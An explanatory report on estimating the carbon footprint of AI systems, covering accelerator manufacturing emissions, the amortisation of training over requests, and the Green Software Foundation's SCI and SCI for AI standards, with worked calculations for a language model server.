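Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg of CO2e for a board that carries eight H100 GPUs. Suppose a company reserves one of the eight for an hour, and the owner expects to keep the board for four years, or 35,040 hours:

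M = 1,312,000 g × (1 ÷ 35,040) × (1 ÷ 8) ≈ 4.7 g

If the GPU answers 1,000 requests in that hour, each request's share of the manufacturing emissions is about 0.005 g. Running the GPU at 700 watts for the same hour emits 280 g at 400 g/kWh, so manufacturing adds less than 2%. At 40 g/kWh, manufacturing makes up 14% of the total.

The formula counts reserved hours, whether or not the GPU is busy. A customer who reserves the GPU for a day and uses it for two hours has to count 112 g, not 9 g, which is reasonable because nobody else could use the GPU that day. But if customers reserve a GPU for only half its life, their shares add up to half of its manufacturing emissions, so the operator has to include idle machines in the calculation to account for the rest.

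### What making one accelerator emits

TE comes from a *life-cycle assessment*, which adds up the emissions from every stage of a product's life, including mining, refining and manufacturing. Until 2025 almost no such figures existed for AI accelerators, and researchers often used a guess of 150 kg per card.

The consultancy WSP calculated Nvidia's figures, and outside reviewers checked them. The figures cover emissions only up to the factory gate, so they leave out delivery and disposal. Memory causes 42% of the H100 board's emissions, the GPUs and other chips 25%, and the cooling parts 18%. Nvidia puts the board for the newer B200 at 2,274 kg, or 284 kg per GPU, compared with 164 kg per GPU for the H100. Memory accounts for 60% of the increase, since each B200 has 180 gigabytes and each H100 has 80.

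*More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an independent estimate for the A100, the H100's predecessor. The researchers took apart broken cards supplied by cloud companies, dissolved the packaging of some chips in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside, and analysed the metals in the other parts. Making one card emitted 127.6 kg, or 141 kg with air freight and disposal.

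Google's figures cover more equipment. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assessed five TPUs and included each chip's share of the host computer and the data centre building.

| Accelerator | Source | kg CO2e each | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | Falk and colleagues | 128 | Card, to the factory gate |
| H100 | Nvidia | 164 | One-eighth of the board, to the factory gate |
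| B200 | Nvidia | 284 | One-eighth of the board, to the factory gate |
| TPU v6e | Schneider and colleagues | 323 | Manufacture and transport |
| TPU v6e | Schneider and colleagues | 692 | The same, plus host computer and building |
| TPU v5p | Schneider and colleagues | 585 | Manufacture and transport |
| TPU v5p | Schneider and colleagues | 1,101 | The same, plus host computer and building |

The TPU v5p's total of 1,101 kg is nearly seven times the H100's 164 kg, but almost half of the TPU figure comes from the host computer and the building, which Nvidia's figure leaves out. Across the five TPUs, the accelerator itself accounts for 47% to 59% of the total, so a footprint that counts only accelerators misses about half of the hardware and construction emissions.

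Over the six-year lifetime that Schneider and colleagues assume, these embodied emissions are 9% to 11% of each TPU's total if electricity has the carbon intensity of Google's local grids. With market-based accounting, the share is 20% to 26%, because Google's contracts lower the reported emissions from electricity but not the embodied emissions.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates the footprint of 174 Nvidia cards from two usually public numbers, the area of the GPU chip and the amount of memory. The formula adds 1.97 kg per square centimetre of GPU, about 1.84 kg per gigabyte of memory and a fixed 33 kg for everything else. It gives 123 kg for the A100, close to the 126 kg published by the French environment agency ADEME. The formula's fixed amount and its memory emissions per square centimetre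 come from ADEME's study, so the two results should be close.

The formula gives 225 kg for the H100, 37% more than Nvidia's figure. Morand and colleagues attribute most of the gap to memory and suggest that different databases could explain it. Part of the gap seems to come from using the wrong memory size. Their memory figure of 176 kg implies 96 gigabytes at 1.84 kg per gigabyte, but Nvidia assessed a card with 80. With 80 gigabytes, the formula gives about 197 kg, which closes nearly half of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the formula's memory density, which is an average for 2015 to 2021. Newer memory stores more per square centimetre, so the formula overestimates how much silicon the memory needs.

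Two studies can also arrive at similar totals but divide them differently among the parts. For the A100, the formula attributes 74 kg to memory and 16 kg to the GPU chip. Falk and colleagues get almost the same total but, by Morand and colleagues' own reading, attribute roughly 90% of the combined emissions of memory and chip to the chip. The matching totals are therefore weak evidence that either study is right.

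The choice of database affects these studies' results more than detailed analysis of the card does. Analysing the metals raised Falk and colleagues' carbon figure by only 1.8%, but switching databases for the GPU and its memory, to a model of chip manufacturing from the research centre imec, changed the result for those parts by about 50%. Nvidia also used the imec model. It collected supplier data for more than 92% of the H100 board by weight, but chips are a small part of the weight and cause most of the emissions. Its list of parts with supplier data doesn't mention memory, the largest source of emissions.

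An error of 50% in TE matters little on an average grid, but it matters considerably on a clean grid or when comparing the manufacturing emissions of two accelerators.

According to all the sources, making newer accelerators causes more emissions. Morand and colleagues estimate that the emissions from making one card rose from about 50 kg to about 200 kg over the past decade. The amount of work each accelerator can do has risen faster. Embodied emissions per TPU nearly doubled between the v4i and the v6e, but they fell by two-thirds per billion billion operations, from 114 to 38 g. Nvidia reports a 24% cut from the H100 to the B200 on a similar basis. Owners get these savings only if they give the faster chip enough work.

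### Lifespan and idle time

The other large assumption is how many useful hours the device will provide. Falk and colleagues divide a card's emissions by its *active hours*, which are its lifespan multiplied by the fraction of the time it is in use. The table applies their method to an H100 with emissions of 164 kg.

| Lifespan | In use all the time | In use half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.2 g per hour | 12.5 g per hour |
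| 4 years | 4.7 g per hour | 9.4 g per hour |
| 6 years | 3.1 g per hour | 6.2 g per hour |

The highest figure is four times the lowest for the same card. Assumptions about how long GPUs last and how much they are used affected estimates for BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters that a research collaboration trained in France in 2022. In the original study, Luccioni and colleagues assumed that the GPUs would last six years and be in use 85% of the time, and assigned 3.64 tonnes of their embodied emissions to training. Falk and colleagues assumed three years of constant use and got 5.8 tonnes, even though they estimated lower embodied emissions per card.

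Heat from constant work wears chips out, so an operator who keeps GPUs busier may have to replace them sooner. In the table, a GPU that lasts three years in constant use has the same emissions per hour of use as one that lasts six years at half use. But most operators replace AI accelerators because faster ones are available, and in that case constant use clearly lowers emissions per hour of use.

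### When the emissions are already sunk

Once an operator has bought a server, the choice of which jobs to run on it doesn't change the emissions from making it. In *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, Bashir, Gohil and colleagues (2024) argue that schedulers should therefore ignore these embodied emissions, and that using SCI to assign jobs to servers can increase a data centre's total emissions.

One example compares two servers in Sweden, where electricity is very clean. The newer one uses about a third less electricity for the same work, but making its processor emitted much more carbon. The figures are in grams of CO2e a year per point on a performance benchmark.

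| | Older server | Newer server |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Electricity for the job | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| SCI | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Data centre's total if the job runs here | 1.39 | 1.12 |

A scheduler that minimises SCI picks the older server. But the company owns both, so the data centre's total includes 0.56 g for making the two processors whichever server runs the job. Choosing the older server makes that total 24% higher than choosing the newer one.

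The example depends on the clean grid. Based on the two processors' rated power, the newer server has the lower SCI score wherever the carbon intensity of electricity is above about 21 g/kWh, and both methods then choose it. The threshold would be higher if the example counted the emissions of whole servers instead of only processors. Even so, the disagreement between the methods is a problem mainly for data centres with very clean power, or for those that wrongly use a market-based intensity close to zero.

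The paper's larger case is a real MIT data centre with 740 servers of 15 types and an average age of 9.5 years. Placing jobs by SCI raised its footprint by nearly 30% at worst, and by more than 5% whenever between 27% and 78% of its capacity was in use. The electricity was again very clean, at an assumed 10 g/kWh. Setting the embodied emissions of servers over five years old to zero, which is only an accounting change, moved jobs to different servers and made the increase larger across a wider range.

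SCI also gives operators a reason to run the steady load on old, inefficient servers and keep new ones for peaks. *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* recommends scheduling work by operational emissions alone and using SCI when buying replacements, because embodied emissions can still be avoided at that point.

This is a good argument about scheduling, but a footprint should still include hardware. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 Amazon paper by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues with the same first author, includes embodied emissions in reports because they are part of providing the service, and excludes them only from decisions about where to run a job. Embodied emissions are also sunk only while the number of servers stays fixed. If a new AI feature keeps a company's GPUs full for two years, the company will probably buy more, so whoever decides whether to launch the feature should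 count the hardware.

### Sharing out a training run

Training emissions are harder to share out than hardware emissions, because a model's working life is less predictable than a server's. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues start with the simplest rule:

training emissions per request = total training emissions ÷ total requests over the model's life

Both numbers on the right are uncertain. The total depends on what counts as training, and BLOOM is one of the few large models whose developers have published enough detail to show how much it varies.

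| What the total includes | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Electricity the GPUs used for the final training run, above their idle power | 24.7 |
| The same, plus idle power and shared infrastructure | 39.3 |
| The same, plus making the hardware | 50.5 |
| The same, plus experiments, failed runs and evaluation | 123.8 |

If BLOOM answered 100 million requests (a number chosen for illustration), each request's share of the training emissions would be 0.25 g by the narrowest definition and 1.24 g by the widest. Both are large compared with the fraction of a gram emitted by running a short text request.

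No fixed multiplier can convert the emissions of a final training run into the total for developing a model. The final run caused about half of the total for OLMo, a family of open language models, but only 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. Developers need more experiments when a design is unfamiliar. A company that reports only its final run could therefore omit half of its development emissions or nearly all of them.

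The location of training also affects its emissions. The electricity used to train BLOOM had a carbon intensity of 57 g/kWh, while the figure for OpenAI's GPT-3 was 429 g/kWh, 7.5 times as much. Developers should publish the energy used for training beside the emissions, so that readers can tell an efficient training run from one on a clean grid.

Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues think companies could already report the emissions of the final training run, including idle power, cooling and a public estimate for making the hardware, using the grid's annual average carbon intensity. Counting the experiments would require records that many developers don't keep. The industry would need to agree on some questions, such as how to divide the emissions of training a base model among the companies that adapt it.

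### How long a model lasts

A company can plan for how long a server will last before it breaks or is replaced. A model doesn't wear out, but a better one can make it obsolete within months. The Amazon paper lists how long several well-known models stayed in service.

| Model | Released | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | About 13 months |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | About 14 months |
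| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | About 16 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 25 months |

The end date is when the developer withdrew the model or released a successor, so people may have used some of these models for longer. This applies especially to Llama 2, because anyone who downloaded it can keep running it.

The number of requests is harder to predict than the number of months. ChatGPT's traffic rose by 55% after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If a rise like that lasted for a model's whole life, it would cut each request's share of the training emissions by about a third.

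Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues recommend a cautious forecast of total requests at launch, regular corrections and a final calculation when the model is retired. Suppose training emits 10,000 tonnes and the developer expects 20 billion requests, so it reports 0.5 g for each. If it retires the model after only 8 billion requests, it has assigned 4,000 tonnes, and the correct figure was 1.25 g per request. Without the final calculation, the other 6,000 tonnes would never appear in any request's footprint, and developers would have a reason to overestimate requests.

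The paper multiplies three possible differences: about 5 for what counts as training, 6 to 25 for the functional unit and 2 for the lifetime. It concludes that two defensible reports on one model could differ by more than a hundredfold. That is true only for an unusually short or long request, because the factor of 6 to 25 describes how much requests differ from one another and cancels out in the average. For the average request, the other two factors give a difference of about tenfold, which still makes comparisons useless unless both reports use the same definitions.

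### Does training dwarf inference?

Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, the web page that introduces SCI for AI, states that emissions from early stages such as data preparation and training "often dwarf inference costs". The Amazon paper provides a way to test this. If T is the total training emissions, N the number of requests over the model's life and c the operational emissions of one request, then training's share of each request's emissions is

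f = T ÷ (T + N × c)

Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues calculated f for a leading model whose training used about 45,000 megawatt-hours.

| Training's share, by requests per day | 10 million | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition of training | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Wide definition of training | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

The Foundation's statement is right for a model with 10 million requests a day but wrong for one with 2.5 billion, which is closer to the traffic of the most popular chatbots. Under the narrow definition, training and inference emissions are equal at about 170 million requests a day. Most models never receive that many, so training may well cause most of their emissions. But a few popular services answer most of the world's requests, and for those requests inference causes most of the emissions.

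The figures for the wide definition probably overstate training's share. The two rows imply totals that differ about fivefold, as BLOOM's smallest and largest totals do. But the paper's narrow definition already includes idle power and hardware, and BLOOM's total with those included rises only 2.5 times, from 50.5 to 123.8 tonnes. Using 2.5 instead of five, training's share at 2.5 billion requests a day would be about 14%.

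The figures also assume light requests. They are consistent with a model that lasts eighteen months and uses about 0.5 Wh per request, if training and inference use equally clean electricity. Long reasoning and agentic tasks use far more. At 5 Wh per request, training's share at 100 million requests a day would fall from 63% to about 15%. The growth of such tasks since the Foundation published its statement has made the statement less likely to hold for a leading model, unless training grows just as fast.

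A company that reports inference alone would therefore leave out a few per cent of the emissions of a very popular chatbot but nearly all the emissions of a specialised model with few users. SCI for AI deals with this by putting training in a separate provider score.

### Counting the same emissions twice

The shares of one-time emissions must add up to the total. If a company assigns all of its GPUs' embodied emissions to inference and also assigns some to training, it counts the training share twice. It should assign each hour's share of a GPU's embodied emissions to the job that held the GPU during that hour.

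Counting embodied emissions across companies is more contentious. The computer scientist Andrew Chien argued in Computer Architecture Today in July 2023 that several companies along a supply chain count the same embodied emissions, so adding them to operational emissions gives hardware too much weight. Ricardo Bianchini, Carole-Jean Wu and about twenty others replied in the same publication that, under the GHG Protocol, different companies' supply-chain emissions should not be added together, and that each tonne appears only once within a single company's inventory.

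The reply is right about footprints. A chip factory's emissions can appear in the factory's own report and in the supply-chain emissions of Nvidia and a cloud company, and each report is correct by itself. Chien's warning applies to anyone who adds the reports together to estimate the whole industry's emissions. In a later post, he also accepted that embodied emissions may be useful for choosing between products, which is close to the advice in *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*.

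Open-weight models cause a worse problem, because no rule sets each user's share. Suppose training a model emitted 10,000 tonnes and 1,000 companies run it. If each of them reports the full amount, their reports include 10 million tonnes for a single training run. If each assumes that the developer has reported it, none of their reports includes any. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues describe three possible rules:

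- The developer reports all the training emissions, and other companies report only their own fine-tuning and inference.
- The developer publishes a figure per download or per request, which other companies add to their own.
- Each company reports a fraction of the total and explains how it chose that fraction.

A published figure per request would be the most useful to customers, but for an open model the developer would have to guess the number of requests, because it can't see those handled on other companies' servers. A figure per download is easy to calculate but would give a student who tried the model once the same share as a company that uses it all day. If each company could choose its own fraction, companies would be tempted to choose small ones. Until the industry agrees on something better, the most workable rule is for the developer to report the total emissions from training,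 and for everyone else to state that their figures leave training out.

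## What the Software Carbon Intensity standard requires

Two companies can apply the formula ((E × I) + M) per R to the same service and get different results, because each has to decide which machines to count, which carbon intensity to use and what to do about training. The Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) standard has rules for some of these decisions, and its extension, SCI for AI, adds more.

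The Green Software Foundation, which wrote both, is a non-profit under the Linux Foundation with nearly 70 members. Its *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* lists Google, Microsoft, Siemens and the bank UBS among its steering members, so some of the companies that write the rules also run systems the rules cover.

### A rate instead of a total

An SCI score is the carbon emissions per unit of work, and lower is better. No software can score zero, because manufacturing its hardware always causes emissions. Navveen Balani, the Green Software Foundation's executive director, argues that a total shows how much a system consumed, while a rate shows how efficiently it did the job people wanted.

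Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests a day at 0.43 g each, or 430 kg in all. Its engineers then cut the score to 0.30 g while traffic doubles. Emissions per request fall by 30%, but the daily total rises to 600 kg. A company with a climate target has to track both figures, because neither alone shows both the engineers' improvement and the growth in emissions.

### How it became an ISO standard

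According to the Green Software Foundation's *Measure What Matters*, the project began in June 2021 and version 1.0 followed in March 2022. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published that version as ISO/IEC 21031:2024 in March 2024. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, adopted it under the PAS procedure, which is for specifications that another organisation has already written.

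ISO approval means that a committee accepted the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification, which is weaker evidence for the measure than a trial in which separate teams scored the same software and got similar answers. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification Achieves ISO Standard Status* overstates the approval by presenting it as confirmation that SCI is a reliable, fair and comparable way to measure software's footprint.

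The Foundation also cites more than fifteen peer-reviewed papers under the heading "Validated by Academia and Industry". One of them, *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, argues that assigning jobs to servers by SCI can raise a data centre's emissions.

### The five steps

The Green Software Foundation's specification sets out a procedure with five steps:

1. **Bound:** list the parts of the system that the score will cover.
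2. **Scale:** choose the functional unit, R, that best describes how the system grows.
3. **Define:** decide for each part whether to measure real use or to model it in a laboratory.
4. **Quantify:** calculate a rate for each part and add the rates together.
5. **Report:** disclose the score, the boundary and the method.

The boundary must include all supporting infrastructure that contributes "significantly" to the software's operation. Examples in the specification include storage, backups, idle machines, testing, training and the user's device. The specification gives no threshold for "significantly", so one team could leave out its users' laptops and another could count them.

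The rates for a system's parts can be added only if they all use the same functional unit. Suppose a chatbot searches a database before it answers, and the database's rate is 0.02 g per read. If each request needs five reads, the database adds 0.1 g per request. The team must publish that conversion factor of five.

For the third step, the specification accepts both main approaches to measuring AI energy. A company can divide a live service's emissions by the number of requests in the same period, as Google did for Gemini, or build a benchmark and measure each run. A benchmark that runs one request at a time can use several times as much energy per request as a busy service, so the choice of approach can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

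Users must also be able to calculate a score without paying for data, services or tools. This favours free sources of carbon intensity data, such as Ember and the EPA, over the IEA's licensed figures.

### Requirements and recommendations

In standards documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. SCI uses "should" for two rules that can greatly change a score.

| Rule | Status |
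|---|---|
| Include supporting infrastructure that contributes significantly | Required |
| Use the same functional unit for every part | Required |
| Include an estimate of embodied emissions for all hardware in the boundary | Required |
| Leave out offsets, certificates and power purchase agreements | Required |
| Calculate the baseline by an identical method | Required |
| Count the energy of reserved hardware, whether or not the software uses it | Recommended |
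| Include cooling and other data-centre overhead | Recommended |
| Use the most detailed data available | Recommended |

The recommendation on reserved hardware can greatly change the reported figure. At one request a second, the hypothetical server described earlier uses 2,150 joules per request, but an operator who left out its idle power would report 150. The recommendation on overhead has a smaller effect, but at the industry's average PUE of 1.52, leaving out the building's overhead still omits about a third of the electricity.

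An auditor could argue that the first rule in the table already covers idle machines and cooling, since both contribute significantly to any large service. But an operator who wanted a low score could cite the word "should" to leave them out. The standard leaves less room for interpretation on embodied emissions, because the formula for M uses the hours a customer reserves. The data can still be rough, because the specification allows simple models where no life-cycle assessment exists.

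The strictest rule bans market-based measures, including carbon credits, renewable energy certificates and power purchase agreements, because the Foundation wants a score to fall only when a team eliminates emissions. The ban applies even to a contract that got a new wind farm built. Google's published market-based figure of 0.03 g for a median Gemini prompt therefore could not serve as an SCI score, while the location-based figure of about 0.09 g meets this rule.

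Under the baseline rule, a team claiming an improvement must keep its measurement methods, assumptions and functional unit the same and vary only the change under test. Suppose a team switches to a smaller model and, in the same report, replaces a carbon intensity of 366 g/kWh with the next year's 345 g/kWh. Its reported operational emissions would fall by nearly 6% even if the new model saved no energy.

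The standard requires a score to go down when a team makes its software more carbon-aware, which includes moving work to hours with cleaner electricity. This conflicts with the rule that lets a team without detailed data use annual carbon intensity. On the invented sunny grid, moving a batch job from 8 pm to noon cuts the average intensity from 300 to 85 g/kWh, but a score based on an annual figure would not change.

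### Marginal in one version, a choice of three in the other

In the ISO edition of the Green Software Foundation's specification, the clause on carbon intensity is titled "Location-based marginal carbon intensity". The Foundation's current text, version 1.1, released in October 2024, uses the term "region-specific" instead and allows the short-run marginal, long-run marginal or average intensity of the grid.

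The server from the first section uses 1 kWh to answer 1,000 requests and has hardware emissions of 28.5 g for the hour. On the example grid, the three permitted intensities give it these scores.

| Carbon intensity | g/kWh | Score per request |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run marginal | 203 | 0.23 g |
| Average | 368 | 0.40 g |
| Short-run marginal | 490 | 0.52 g |

All three comply with version 1.1, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. Judging by the heading of the relevant clause, the middle one would not comply with the ISO edition. The specification doesn't state whether to use direct or life-cycle emission factors, a choice that would move the average on this grid from 368 to 300 g/kWh.

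Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci* reproduces the release notes, which list the new wording among "editorial updates" that the working group approved on 18 April, but the change is substantive. In the earlier example of a job moved from California to Ontario, the score would fall with average intensity and rise with marginal intensity, so a team using version 1.1 could report the move as either improving or worsening its score.

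The change was probably sensible, because average figures are free for most countries and marginal ones are hard to check. It also doesn't appear to have been made to benefit members of the standards working group, since its co-chair, Henry Richardson, works for WattTime, which supplies marginal data. "Calculated according to SCI" is not enough information, so a report should also name the version of the standard and the type of intensity used.

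### The workshops behind SCI for AI

The base specification was written for all software and has little guidance on AI. It advises developers to optimise their models, start from pre-trained ones or train on optimised hardware, and it lists a training run as a possible functional unit. According to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI*, the Foundation invited its members to six 90-minute workshops, from 28 January to 11 February 2025, to work out what was missing. Participants came from more than twenty organisations, including Google, IBM, Microsoft, Siemens, WattTime and Electricity Maps.

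They began by judging the existing measures, using a list of questions that Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) calls a rubric. Some questions concerned ease of adoption:

- Can the measure cope with new kinds of AI, such as agents?
- Does it show which component or stage causes the emissions?
- Does it work before a system is built as well as after?
- Can a non-specialist understand it?
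- Does it cover every type of AI, and closed models as well as open ones?

The rest asked whether competing organisations had agreed on the measure, whether it had a patent policy and whether it fitted existing standards for carbon accounting.

| Measure | What the participants valued | What they found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Green AI Index, from the Green AI Institute | Covers carbon and water, and fits regulation in the EU, the US and China | Needs very detailed measurements; no case study |
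| EcoLogits | Gives quick estimates for closed models | Leaves out training; users can't adjust the method |
| AI Energy Score | Direct, repeatable measurements | Covers only GPU energy during inference |

AI Energy Score got 4 on a five-point scale for how easily people could understand it, and the other two got 3. The report lists AI Energy Score's unit as CO2e per 1,000 requests, though the leaderboard ranks models by watt-hours.

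The rubric has a serious gap because it has no question about accuracy. EcoLogits could have met every criterion while misjudging the size of the closed models it covers. The questions about consensus and patents also favor the process the Foundation was following. The Foundation later found, correctly, that no existing measure was built by consensus or had a route to certification, but this is little help in deciding which measure gives the best numbers.

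The participants also asked what each measure would encourage people to do. A measure that accepts offsets encourages companies to buy them. AI Energy Score excludes differences between grids by design, so it gives no credit for running a model where electricity is cleaner. The Foundation wanted its score to reward better chips, smaller models, cleaner grids and less wasteful training.

Two independent teams should be able to score the same system using only the published text of the Software Carbon Intensity standard and get comparable figures.

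### The provider score and the consumer score

The Green Software Foundation's steering committee ratified SCI for AI in December 2025, eleven months after the proposal, according to the Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*. The specification divides an AI system's life into two measurement boundaries, each with its own score. The fullest public account of these boundaries is the Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026).

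| | Provider score | Consumer score |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Inception, design, development, deployment, retirement | Operation and monitoring |
| What it covers | Planning, collecting and cleaning data, generating synthetic data, training, evaluation, optimisation, integration and testing | Inference servers, scaling, monitoring, data management, storage, the user's interface, connections to tools |
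| Functional unit | Operation, training token or parameter | Depends on the type of system |

The names are easy to misread because "consumer" refers to a stage of the system's life, when the model is being run. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the emissions belong in the consumer score, even though OpenAI provides the service and servers belonging to OpenAI or its partners use the electricity. The company that has to supply the data is therefore often the provider.

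The consumer boundary also covers more than most published figures do. It includes any outside tools that an agent calls, as well as software on the user's side, which Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a Gemini prompt leaves out.

Sources differ on whom the specification addresses. The Foundation's announcement calls on providers to measure and disclose both scores. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies that buy AI services, describes SCI for AI as a customer-facing specification that sets out how customers should organise their accounts but doesn't oblige providers to disclose anything. The second description is closer to practice, since the specification is voluntary and a customer can't calculate a consumer score for a closed model without the provider's data.

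### A unit for each kind of system

For the consumer score, the specification assigns a functional unit to each type of AI.

| Type of system | Functional unit |
|---|---|
| Large language model | Token |
| Image generation | Image |
| Video generation | Second of video |
| Agent | Completed workflow |
| Document analysis | Page |
| Classification | Inference |
| Translation | Character |
| Speech recognition | Second of audio |

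Fixed units make scores easier to compare. Most of them also count something the user wanted, such as a page read or an image made, but the token is the exception. The Foundation describes this unit as a token processed, which appears to count input and output tokens together, though an output token can use more than thirty times as much energy as an input token.

The very small model that Vellaisamy and colleagues tested used about 0.03 joules per token processed when it answered a 4,000-token prompt with 100 tokens, and about 0.08 when it answered with 500. The score for electricity would be more than two and a half times as high for the longer answer, even with the same model and server.

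The Green Software Foundation's first worked example reports emissions per request rather than per token. *Introducing GSF Reference Implementations* describes a program that answers a question with three calls to a language model, one to plan, one to collect information and one to write. The example uses the request as its unit because the user asked one question. This is better for the user and close to the unit for agents, but it means that a chatbot's developer can find support for both units in the Foundation's material.

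Providers choose among three units. Emissions per floating-point operation (FLOP) reflect how efficient the hardware and algorithms are, emissions per training token reflect how well developers select their data, and emissions per parameter reflect how compact the model is. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then trains a second model of the same size on 20 trillion tokens.

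| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total training emissions | 6,000 t | 12,000 t |
| Per billion billion operations | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Per training token | 0.6 mg | 0.6 mg |
| Per parameter | 12 mg | 24 mg |

Emissions doubled, but only one of the three scores changed, so a developer who can choose the unit has a reason to avoid the unit behind that score. The specification also asks providers to separate gross from effective values. If only 100 billion of the first model's parameters are active for each token, its score is 12 mg per parameter using the gross count and 60 mg using the effective count.

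### How training is allocated

The workshops had planned to count training, testing and evaluation as a kind of embodied emission, M, and spread their emissions over later use, much as the standard does with the emissions from making a server. The ratified version puts all three in the provider score instead. The free course for the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Fundamentals badge* teaches that training and inference need "separate metrics and separate accountability".

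The separation helps because nobody has to guess how many requests a model will answer before its developer retires it. A provider can calculate its score as soon as training ends, and the score won't change if the model proves unpopular.

The disadvantage is that the two scores can't be added. SCI allows addition only for rates with the same functional unit, and none of the provider units is a request. To convert 0.6 mg per training token into emissions per request, a customer would have to multiply by the 10 trillion training tokens and divide by the number of requests over the model's life. With 20 billion requests, that gives 0.3 g, which is comparable to the roughly 0.4 g from running the request. Developers rarely publish either the token count or the request count, and the Foundation's account of the specification gives no rule for the conversion.

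### Trying it out

The base specification requires that people without much experience or training be able to follow it. Users of SCI for AI have needed more help. In June 2026 the Green Software Foundation began a 12-week programme in which Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens each applied SCI for AI to one of their own systems, according to its *SCI for AI Bootcamp*.

One of the four ran its software on someone else's hardware. The team knew how much data moved through the system but not how much power the machines used, and it wasn't clear whether the software company or the hardware owner should supply that figure. The specification can't fix this problem, and anyone who builds on a rented server or a commercial model will also face it and have to estimate E with one of the methods described earlier.

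Regulation could supply some of the missing data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy use, and the Foundation proposes SCI for AI as a method for doing so. The two match only partly, because the Act covers energy and SCI for AI measures emissions. Only regulators, not the public, see the energy figures, and those figures alone don't determine emissions. In the Foundation's example, a training run that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours causes about 20 tonnes of CO2e in Sweden and 700 in Poland.

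The Foundation concedes that energy is simpler to measure and verify, and that nobody independently checks SCI scores. Members certify their own calculations under its certification programme.

### The ISO submission and the sister standards

SCI for AI is not an ISO standard. The Green Software Foundation planned to submit it in the second quarter of 2026. By the summer, the account of the training programme gave the submission date as "later this year". On 1 October, a press release from the Green Software Foundation (2026) named only the original SCI specification as an ISO standard.

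The submission had apparently still not happened by late November, when the Green Software Foundation's *Building Standards Through AI-Facilitated Consensus* listed SCI for AI as "ratified", the sixth of the Foundation's seven stages and the last before "published". The Foundation describes the method of SCI for AI as ISO-standardised, but this is true only of the formula and rules that SCI for AI inherits from the SCI standard.

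ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee has assigned resource-efficient software to its subcommittee on sustainability and data centres, which is starting with a technical report this year. The newsletter doesn't mention SCI for AI. The original SCI took two years to go from version 1.0 to an ISO standard, so a submission at the end of 2026 might not produce a standard until 2028. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* counts more than a dozen groups that claim to be developing standards for AI emissions and finds none in wide use.

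The Foundation is also working on scores for other resources. Software Energy Intensity (SEI) will measure energy and Software Water Intensity (SWI) will measure water. Both were at the pre-draft stage in November. An energy score would let engineers compare two versions of a program without the grid's carbon intensity affecting the result. The water score will have two forms, one for the volume of water used and one that adjusts this volume for water scarcity where the data centre uses it. A version of SCI for websites is further along and has a full draft.

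## Working out an SCI score for a language model service

Calculating an SCI score for a language model service requires the server's power, the building's energy overhead, the carbon intensity of the grid, the embodied emissions of the hardware and the number of requests. In this invented example, a company runs a model on its own server in Germany.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Server power at the wall, eight GPUs | 6 kW |
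| PUE | 1.2 |
| Grid carbon intensity, Germany, 2024 | 337 g/kWh |
| Embodied emissions, including the rest of the server | 1,000 kg per GPU |
| Expected lifespan | 5 years (43,800 hours) |
| Requests | 20,000 an hour |

The boundary covers the server and the building's cooling and power losses, but not storage, the network or users' devices. The carbon intensity is a location-based annual average, the functional unit is one request, and the calculation covers one hour.

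1. Energy: 6 kW × 1 hour × 1.2 = 7.2 kWh
2. Operational emissions: 7.2 kWh × 337 g/kWh = 2,426 g
3. Embodied emissions: 8 × 1,000,000 g ÷ 43,800 hours = 183 g
4. Score: (2,426 g + 183 g) ÷ 20,000 requests = 0.130 g per request

The company owns the whole server, so the third step counts all eight GPUs for the full hour.

SCI for AI sets the token as the unit for language models. If the average request has 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the server processes 26 million tokens an hour and the score is 0.1 milligrams per token.

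### The same server in Sweden, and at half load

Sweden generates most of its electricity from hydro and nuclear power. At 8 g/kWh, the server's electricity accounts for only 58 g an hour, while the hardware's share stays at 183 g. If traffic also halves, the server's power falls only to 5 kW.

| | Germany, full load | Germany, half load | Sweden, full load | Sweden, half load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
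| Requests per hour | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Electricity, g per hour | 2,426 | 2,022 | 58 | 48 |
| Hardware, g per hour | 183 | 183 | 183 | 183 |
| Score, g per request | 0.130 | 0.220 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

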